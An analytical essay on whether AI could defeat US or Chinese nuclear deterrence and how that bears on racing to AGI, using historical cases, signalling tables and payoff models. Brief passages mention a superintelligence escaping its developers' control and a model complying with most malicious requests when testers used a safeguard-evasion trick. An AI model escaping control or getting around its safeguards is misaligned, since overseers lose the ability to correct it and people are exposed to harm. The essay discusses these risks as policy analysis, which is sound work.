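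China's government says little about why it is expanding its nuclear arsenal and maintains that it keeps only the forces it needs for its security. Chinese experts have complained for years about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks politics matters too, because Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make the United States accept China's rise.

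Russia's explanation is clearer. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and presented them as an answer to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. He was responding to something the United States had already done, and to interceptors that could have stopped only a tiny fraction of Russia's missiles.

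Neither country appears to have publicly blamed American AI rhetoric for a change in its nuclear forces. But both have reacted strongly to missile defence, a much older threat to their ability to retaliate, without waiting for that threat to become real. In May 2025 they jointly condemned the new American missile shield as destabilising when it was little more than an announcement. They would probably react similarly to an announced plan to find their submarines with AI.

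### Would silence reassure anyone?

People who defend blunt talk can reply that governments watch what their rivals build, and that China would notice an American lead even if nobody in Washington mentioned it. The hydrogen bomb is a good example. Supporters of a crash programme warned that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", while opponents thought America's margin of safety was large enough to wait. Soviet scientists had already started work when President Truman announced in January 1950 that America would go ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to build the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity, and carried on.

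A statement is evidence of a country's intentions only if a country with different intentions would be less likely to make it. Suppose Chinese analysts begin by thinking there is an even chance that the United States means to disarm China. The likelihoods below are invented, and each row is a separate case:

| What the United States does | Likelihood if it means to disarm China | Likelihood if it doesn't | China's new estimate that it does |
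|---|---|---|---|
| Promises restraint | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| Boasts of dominance | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Puts detectors where Chinese submarines patrol | 80% | 10% | 89% |

American politicians boast about dominance in energy, space and sport, so China learns fairly little from another boast. It learns even less from a promise of restraint, because a government planning an attack would readily make one. The detectors are far better evidence of intentions, since a government with peaceful aims would have much less reason to pay for them.

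But this calculation assumes that China already knows what AI could do. Statements can also change a rival's beliefs about the technology. Jervis argued that the American debate largely shaped what other countries, and to a lesser extent Soviet leaders, believed about whether a larger nuclear arsenal brought political advantages. He thought few people would have judged either superpower by the size of its stockpile if American officials had consistently said that extra missiles were useless once a country could retaliate. By the same logic, an American president who says that AI decides everything makes it harder for Chinese officials to argue at home that second place is good enough.

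Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme is the nearest historical test, because he announced an ambitious aim long before anyone could achieve it. In 1983 he asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The analyst Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents, found that the Soviet Union responded by starting many military research programmes, many of them built around existing projects, but later concluded that cheaper countermeasures would work. The announcement did more obvious damage to diplomacy. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed over limits on the missile-defence programme. Some of Reagan's admirers argue that the programme also helped convince Gorbachev that his country couldn't keep up. If they are right, declaring a bold aim can discourage a rival, but historians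 still dispute how much the programme contributed.

Defenders of blunt talk also say that openly stated resolve deters rivals, which is sometimes true, and Jervis took the worry about looking weak seriously. But he pointed out that states tend to stand firm on whatever matters most to them, so two rivals can both show that they will fight to protect their own security. The United States can say that it will defend its allies, keep its submarines safe and respond to an attack on its datacentres without saying that it wants to dominate China. Declaring that aim adds very little to those threats and gives China a reason to expect further demands if it backs down.

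### What would more careful language look like?

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani recommends that governments carefully calibrate statements about the need to race to advanced AI or to be first with a "wonder weapon". She thinks they should do this whatever happens with AI, because such statements could worsen a nuclear competition that is dangerous even if every country keeps its deterrent. Winter-Levy adds that a country that merely fears for its weapons might build more warheads. It might also drive its missile launchers faster or communicate with them less, which would make accidents more likely.

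The advice is sound, but following it has some drawbacks. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." An official who wants money for datacentres, or even for safety research, gives up a useful argument by not mentioning the race. Vague language could also hide a real policy from voters, who would need to know if their government intended to build the means to disarm China.

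Matching rhetoric to policy works best when the rhetoric is more threatening than the policy, as it seems to be in the *AI Action Plan*. If the administration mainly wants the world to buy American chips and software, it could say so and would give up only a slogan. The government can't stop private citizens from writing about superintelligence and nuclear war, but officials can say publicly that it doesn't share their aims.

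More ambitiously, the United States could declare that it does not seek to use AI to take away China's ability to retaliate. Washington has long avoided admitting that the two countries are mutually vulnerable, partly because allies such as Japan fear that China would then feel freer to use its conventional forces. In a smaller precedent, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

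Words alone would do little, as the table suggests, so the United States would also have to give something up. Jervis proposed that a country could reassure its rival by not developing the ability to hunt missile submarines. He thought navies could keep that mission separate from their other work, though not easily, because a navy has to study submarine detection to learn whether its own boats are safe, and it needs some of the same equipment to protect merchant ships from attack submarines.

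AI would make this harder. If the US Navy trained a model to find weaknesses in how its own submarines hide, the model would also learn a good deal about finding China's. The navy could still choose not to put detectors in the waters where China's missile submarines patrol. China could check for itself whether detectors were there, but not what the model had learned.

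## What remains of the case for racing if nuclear deterrence survives?

If AI could never have defeated China's nuclear deterrent, the United States would give up very little by promising to leave that deterrent alone. It would still have reasons to want good AI, and some of them might be reasons to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote to *Against racing to AGI* that without a decisive advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the losers could resist the winner together and might catch up. They also doubt that the competition would still be a race, since it would have no finish line, and they point out that there is no "GDP race" either.

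Some of the case for racing would remain. How much depends on whether a country has to stay ahead of its rivals or only close enough behind that none of them can exploit the gap.

| Reason for racing | If nuclear deterrence survives | What the reason supports |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest by a rival | Almost disappears for nuclear powers | Keeping up, mainly to protect the deterrent |
| Conventional defeat | Remains, away from the homeland | Keeping up, with a short lead in cyberdefence |
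| Economic decline | Remains | Keeping up |
| Automated repression and its export | Remains, and becomes harder to reverse | Slowing the rival |
| Influence over norms | Remains | Staying somewhat ahead |
| Time for safety work | Remains, and the leader can spend more of its lead | Staying ahead, preferably by slowing the rival |

### Which dangers can a country meet by keeping up?

In Fearon's comparison, nuclear weapons turned struggles between great powers from wrestling matches into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country whose survival is at stake can bid high even with old warheads and second-best AI. To avoid conquest, the United States needs to know what a rival's AI might do to American submarines, but it doesn't need to build AGI first. Taiwan and Japan have no nuclear weapons, so their safety depends much more on who would win a conventional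 war nearby.

Fearon thinks better targeting could help China at the start of an attack on Taiwan, when it would try to disable American forces in the western Pacific. Chinese missiles already threaten those forces. He proposes protecting conventional missiles as states protect nuclear ones, using submarines, mobile launchers and bombers that are hard to find. This would take money and time, but it would not require a lead over China in AI.

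He thinks the greatest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient, because new weapons need factories and trained forces. In his view, how well a country does this probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI, so a country six months behind in AI could still be ahead in drones.

Hacking is different because a cyberweapon doesn't need a factory. If both sides can get into each other's military systems, neither can fully trust its own equipment, and Fearon thinks this might make both slower to attack. If only one side can do it, that side gains a large advantage, at least for a while. The AI model Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Anthropic says that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like it, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American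 infrastructure. Instead, Firefox's developers got access to the model and fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

A lead of a few months is valuable in cyber defence because defenders can repair their software before a rival can attack it. But they must regain that lead with each new model, and it helps only the organisations that get early access.

Coming second would also cost money. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might let an economy grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. If the leader grew that fast for two years while its rival grew by 2 percent a year, the leader's economy would gain about 16 to 38 percent on the rival's. That would be a heavy loss, but a country could survive it, and the gap would stop widening if the rival then adopted the same AI and grew just as fast.

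Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in the same collection as Fearon's chapter that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting to make better use of it. This works only if a follower can catch up, so the economic reason for racing would be much stronger if self-improving AI kept widening the lead.

### Which reasons support a lead?

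If deterrence survives, automated repression is harder to undo, because no foreign army could safely remove a nuclear-armed government that relied on it. That makes preventing such repression more valuable, but an American lead in AI would do little to prevent it. Anthropic describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. This didn't require the best AI in the world, because police only need AI good enough to watch citizens who have nothing comparable. Denying China chips could limit how many people its police can watch closely, whether American AI is two months or two years ahead.

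An American lead might do more to limit the export of AI tools for repression, but price matters as well as quality. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run datacentres across poorer countries, offering cheap models that are slightly worse than American ones. A foreign autocrat might prefer the Chinese models even if the American ones were much better, particularly if the American companies refused to help with surveillance.

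Amodei also wants an international taboo under which some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda would count as crimes against humanity. Democracies could promote that taboo by giving up such uses themselves, even if they don't lead in AI.

The case for a lead is stronger on norms, because a company that sells the best product has more say over how people use it. Anthropic thinks countries are competing on four fronts: the quality of their models, how widely they use AI at home, how much of it they sell abroad, and how politically stable they stay as AI changes the economy. It considers quality the most important, but accepts that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

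Norms matter most for safety. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on physical security to come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons, and nuclear weapons can't deter terrorists who have no country to protect.

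An American lead could delay the day when a model with weak safeguards can design a dangerous disease, leaving more time to prepare vaccines. But Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models, so a faster American programme might bring that day closer. Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest in preventing such weapons from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, although control would be harder because AI and biotechnology have so many peaceful uses.

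The best remaining argument for a lead is that the leader can use it to improve safety. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays within the range it knows how to handle. When tests show that its next AI will fall outside that range, the developer has to be able to stop. A lead lets it stop without a rival overtaking it.

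A race takes that freedom away, and it also leaves less time for research. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. A defender of racing can reply that researchers need powerful models to study, and could use them as assistants, so it is better to reach powerful AI early and then pause. Whether this works depends on what the rival does. Suppose both countries are approaching a level of AI that needs a lot of safety work before anyone can use it safely:

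| | US reaches it | China reaches it | Time the US can spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes pace | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| US sprints, China doesn't respond | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |
| US sprints, China speeds up too | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| US keeps its pace and slows China | Month 36 | Month 54 | 18 months |

The sprint triples the safety margin, from six months to 18, if China doesn't speed up in response. If China speeds up by the same amount, the United States still has six months, and everyone has a year less to write laws, protect infrastructure and negotiate. Slowing China also gives 18 months, without making the danger arrive sooner.

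If nuclear deterrence survives, a lead is more useful because the leading government can use more of it for safety. A government with an 18-month lead could spend nearly all of it on safety if falling behind meant losing export sales, but would want to keep most of it in reserve if falling behind meant losing its nuclear deterrent.

### How much would racing be worth?

An example with invented numbers shows how the remaining reasons add up. Suppose losing the race costs a country 100 if the winner can disarm it and 20 if the winner can't. Let q be the chance that the winner could disarm others. The average cost of losing is

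100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q

Suppose also that racing cuts the chance of losing by 20 percentage points. The benefit of racing is then 0.2 × (20 + 80q), where 20 + 80q is the expected harm from losing. If q is 0.5, the expected harm is 60 and the benefit is 12. If q is 0.05, the expected harm is 24 and the benefit is 4.8.

Now suppose that racing adds a risk r of a catastrophe that costs 100. Racing is worthwhile only if 100r is less than the benefit, so the highest acceptable r is 12 percent when q is 0.5 and 4.8 percent when q is 0.05. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

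| Change to the example | Highest acceptable r if q = 0.5 | Highest acceptable r if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 4.8% |
| Racing cuts the chance of losing by 5 points instead of 20 | 3% | 1.2% |
| Losing without being disarmed costs 50 instead of 20 | 15% | 10.5% |
| Losing without being disarmed costs 5 instead of 20 | 10.5% | about 2% |
| The catastrophe costs 500 instead of 100 | 2.4% | about 1% |

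The case for racing depends heavily on how much racing improves a country's chances of building AGI first. If the rival responds by racing just as hard, the improvement could be close to zero, and little or no added risk would be acceptable. The case also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be several times worse than domination by a rival should accept far less risk.

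When q is small, its exact value doesn't matter much. Cutting q from 5 percent to zero would only lower the acceptable risk from 4.8 to 4 percent. At q = 0.05, losing the race means an average loss of 24 points, with 5 coming from the chance of being disarmed and 19 from the chance of losing without being disarmed. People who agree that deterrence will probably survive can therefore still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how bad an ordinary second place would be.

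The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues leads to similar arithmetic. In their model, A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, and c is the harm that both countries suffer if either one races. If only one country races, the other still has a chance x of coming first. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose x is 0.3, so that racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. As before, the average harm from losing, A − B, is 60 when q is 0.5 and 24 when q is 0.05, which makes the left side 12 or 4.8. If c is 8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when q is 0.5, but when q is 0.05 they are in a coordination game like the trust dilemma, so restraint can last.

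But each country would still race if it expected the other to. In the model, a country suffers all of the shared harm as soon as its rival races, so it has nothing more to lose by joining in. If deterrence survives, mutual restraint is stable once both countries have chosen it, but deterrence doesn't lead them to choose it.

Profits could also keep the race going. In a longer version of the model, countries earn money from ordinary AI progress in each round before AGI arrives. If each country picks one strategy and sticks to it, restraint holds when

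((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C is what a country gets per round when both hold back, and F is what it gets by racing alone. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.05, the left side is about −0.36, so countries stop holding back if racing alone gets them more than about 0.36 extra per round. That is tiny on a scale where an ordinary loss is −20. Commercial competition could therefore keep countries racing long after the military reason had gone.

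### Does surviving deterrence make racing safer too?

So far the example has treated r as fixed, but part of r is the risk that a frightened rival attacks. A rival that trusts its own deterrent has less reason to do that. Loss of control and the concentration of power at home make up the rest of r, and surviving deterrence does much less about those. Suppose they add 5 percentage points between them:

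| | Benefit of racing | Added risk of war | Other added risks | Total cost of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, and the rival knows it | 12 | 6% | 5% | 11 |
| q = 0.05, and the rival knows it | 4.8 | 1% | 5% | 6 |
| q = 0.05, but the rival believes it is 0.5 | 4.8 | 6% | 5% | 11 |

With these numbers, racing is barely worthwhile when deterrence may well fail, and not worthwhile when it will probably survive. But other numbers would reverse the result. The benefit falls by 7.2 when q drops from 0.5 to 0.05, so racing would become more attractive if the risk of war fell by more than 7.2 percentage points. Opponents of racing therefore can't both rely on the danger of preventive war and say deterrence is secure, unless they think rivals won't see that it is secure.

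Such a mistake is quite possible. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what it can do. In the last row of the table, the United States gains little from racing because it can't disarm the other country, but it takes a large risk because that country expects it to try.

Tegmark calls the race suicidal because developers could lose control of AGI, and that danger is just as great if China's submarines are safe. America's nuclear weapons can't protect it from its own AI. How much the danger falls with q depends on why q is low. If AI can't defeat a nuclear deterrent because AI progress has slowed, it will probably also be easier to control. If it can't because oceans are large and noisy, a superintelligence could fail to find the submarines and still escape its developers.

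Nuclear weapons don't protect citizens from their own government either. Fearon cites a study of coups in which a head of state, military officer or AI project leader controls an AI workforce loyal only to them. Amodei warns that AI companies could also use their products to influence tens or hundreds of millions of customers. A slower programme would leave more time to set up checks on these leaders and companies.

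The political scientist Sarah Kreps's case for speed doesn't depend on the winner disarming anyone. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. But if deterrence survives, misjudging a rival's AI is less likely to be fatal, so there is less to gain from shortening it. Openness would help at any speed, and a close race gives companies and governments more reason to be secretive.

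### Which policies fit a world in which deterrence holds?

The most direct way to reduce the risk of being disarmed is to protect the nuclear forces. Suppose again that q is 0.5, and that a country that doesn't race has a 40 percent chance of losing. Its average loss is 0.4 × 60, or 24. Racing cuts its chance of losing to 20 percent, which lowers the average loss by 12. If the country instead protects its deterrent and cuts q to 0.05, its average loss falls to 0.4 × 24, or 9.6. That is a reduction of 14.4, slightly more than racing achieves, and it doesn't require anybody to build AGI sooner. But if protection only cut q to 0.3, the average loss would fall by just 6.4.

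Fearon suggests several ways to protect nuclear deterrence. Governments could separate their nuclear command systems more rigorously from other networks and give crews printed tables of random codes that hackers can't reach. He also relays his co-author Andrew Lim's idea that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign navies couldn't hunt them.

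Some other options would preserve deterrence but make accidents more likely. A country could program its missiles so that they need no contact after launch, or smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance. A government that protects its forces early has less reason to consider these options.

Protecting the deterrent does not help defend Taiwan, support American exports or protect people living under surveillance. Export controls on chips address more of the remaining reasons for racing. They can give the democracies more influence over norms and more time for safety, and limit the computing power available for repression. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

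Critics say the controls encourage China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that China launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls began. That shows China already wanted its own chips, though the controls may have made it more determined. Controls could also make agreements harder to reach, because China might refuse to discuss AI safety with a country that is trying to hold it back. Anthropic, however, expects such talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. If deterrence survives, a smaller lead would not endanger the United States' existence, so it can trade some of its controls for an agreement.

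Frelinger and Mueller start from the risks on the way to AGI. Their AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry hard to disrupt and prepare defences against its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), gives more detail. According to the post, the strategy's authors think the case for an all-out race relies on five assumptions:

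- the United States will get to AGI first
- the benefits will come quickly
- rivals won't attack to prevent it
- the advantage will last
- society will cope with the disruption.

If each of the five claims independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

The post says the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures quickly and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses. It argues that the strategy contradicts itself by relying on the new centre to spot dangerous uses in time, even though it assumes that spies probably can't tell when a rival is close to AGI. The contradiction is only partial, because the centre could watch for large deployments, such as networks of submarine detectors, but would do much worse at detecting a secret improvement in analysing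 satellite images.

According to the post, the strategy is also probably not cheap. In his earlier chapter, Mueller conceded that a country pays for most such defences in advance, and that a few unprotected weak points can make the rest nearly useless. But resilience is also useful in peacetime. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive AI strategy.

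Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would gather as much intelligence as possible on the other's progress. The United States would also invest enough in AI to avoid falling "decisively behind". Among these policies, this is the clearest case for keeping up without trying to dominate. Mazarr thinks this is enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country control. If it arrived suddenly, a country that had aimed only to keep up could be vulnerable.

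A negotiated limit would go further, and surviving deterrence makes one easier to accept, because a violation that inspectors miss wouldn't necessarily be fatal to the country. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposes in his chapter that inspectors check how companies use their chips. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so if a company can show what most of its chips were doing, little computing power remains for a secret project. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest in the same collection that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on separate hardware. Access to government contracts would give companies a reason to join.

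Such agreements may have a broader political basis than the rhetoric suggests. Predd and colleagues argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people in charge of their own lives, and enough stability between competing powers to build that way of living. When a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai introduced their paper to Chinese readers in March 2026, it singled out a line saying that neither America nor China wants to lose the ability to decide its own future. Secure nuclear forces on both sides already protect much of that ability from foreign attack, so each country has a reason to let the other keep them.

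### What if nobody can tell in time whether deterrence has survived?

The best reply from defenders of racing is that all these policies assume deterrence will survive, which nobody will be able to check. The United States can't fully test whether its submarines would survive a secret Chinese AI until China attacks. If the fast takeoff that worries Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview did undermine deterrence, a country that had decided not to race couldn't go back and start earlier.

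Uncertainty about q strengthens the case for racing, but only in proportion to how much it raises the average q. Suppose someone thinks q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. The average is 0.275, which makes racing worth 8.4 in the original example. That is more than the 4.8 it would be worth if q were 0.05, but much less than the 20 it would be worth if the winner could certainly disarm its rivals.

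The danger of deciding too late is a more serious point, and a strong argument against falling years behind, because a country that far behind couldn't recover if deterrence began to fail. A country only a few months behind might still recover by keeping its researchers and datacentres ready and speeding up if it sees signs of trouble, although this could fail if the leader's AI were improving itself very quickly.

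The *Analytical Evaluation Report*'s main objection to the Rideout strategy is that a country might only postpone its irrelevance by riding out the arrival of self-improving AI. That may be true economically, because a country has to match its competitors to stay important. But to deter an invasion, a country needs a few submarines that the leader can't find, and it may be able to hide them without matching anything else the leader has.

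A government can also look for its own weaknesses before it is attacked. The US Navy could use the best available AI to hunt American submarines and check the results against their actual positions. If the AI failed, that would be some evidence that Chinese AI of similar quality would fail too. If it succeeded, the navy would know what to fix. This requires AI about as good as China's, but a small lead would be better because the Americans could find a weakness six months before the Chinese did. That might be enough time to change patrol routes, replace a noisy pump or deploy decoys, but not to design and build a new class of submarine.

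Uncertainty about whether nuclear deterrence will survive AGI is a good reason for the United States to want a modest lead and to use some of it to test its own deterrent, but a much weaker reason to sprint. Whether developers can control AGI may also remain unknown until it is too late, and a sprint leaves less time to answer either question. If the United States brought AGI forward by a year and China kept pace, both navies would have a year less to find out whether their submarines were still safe.
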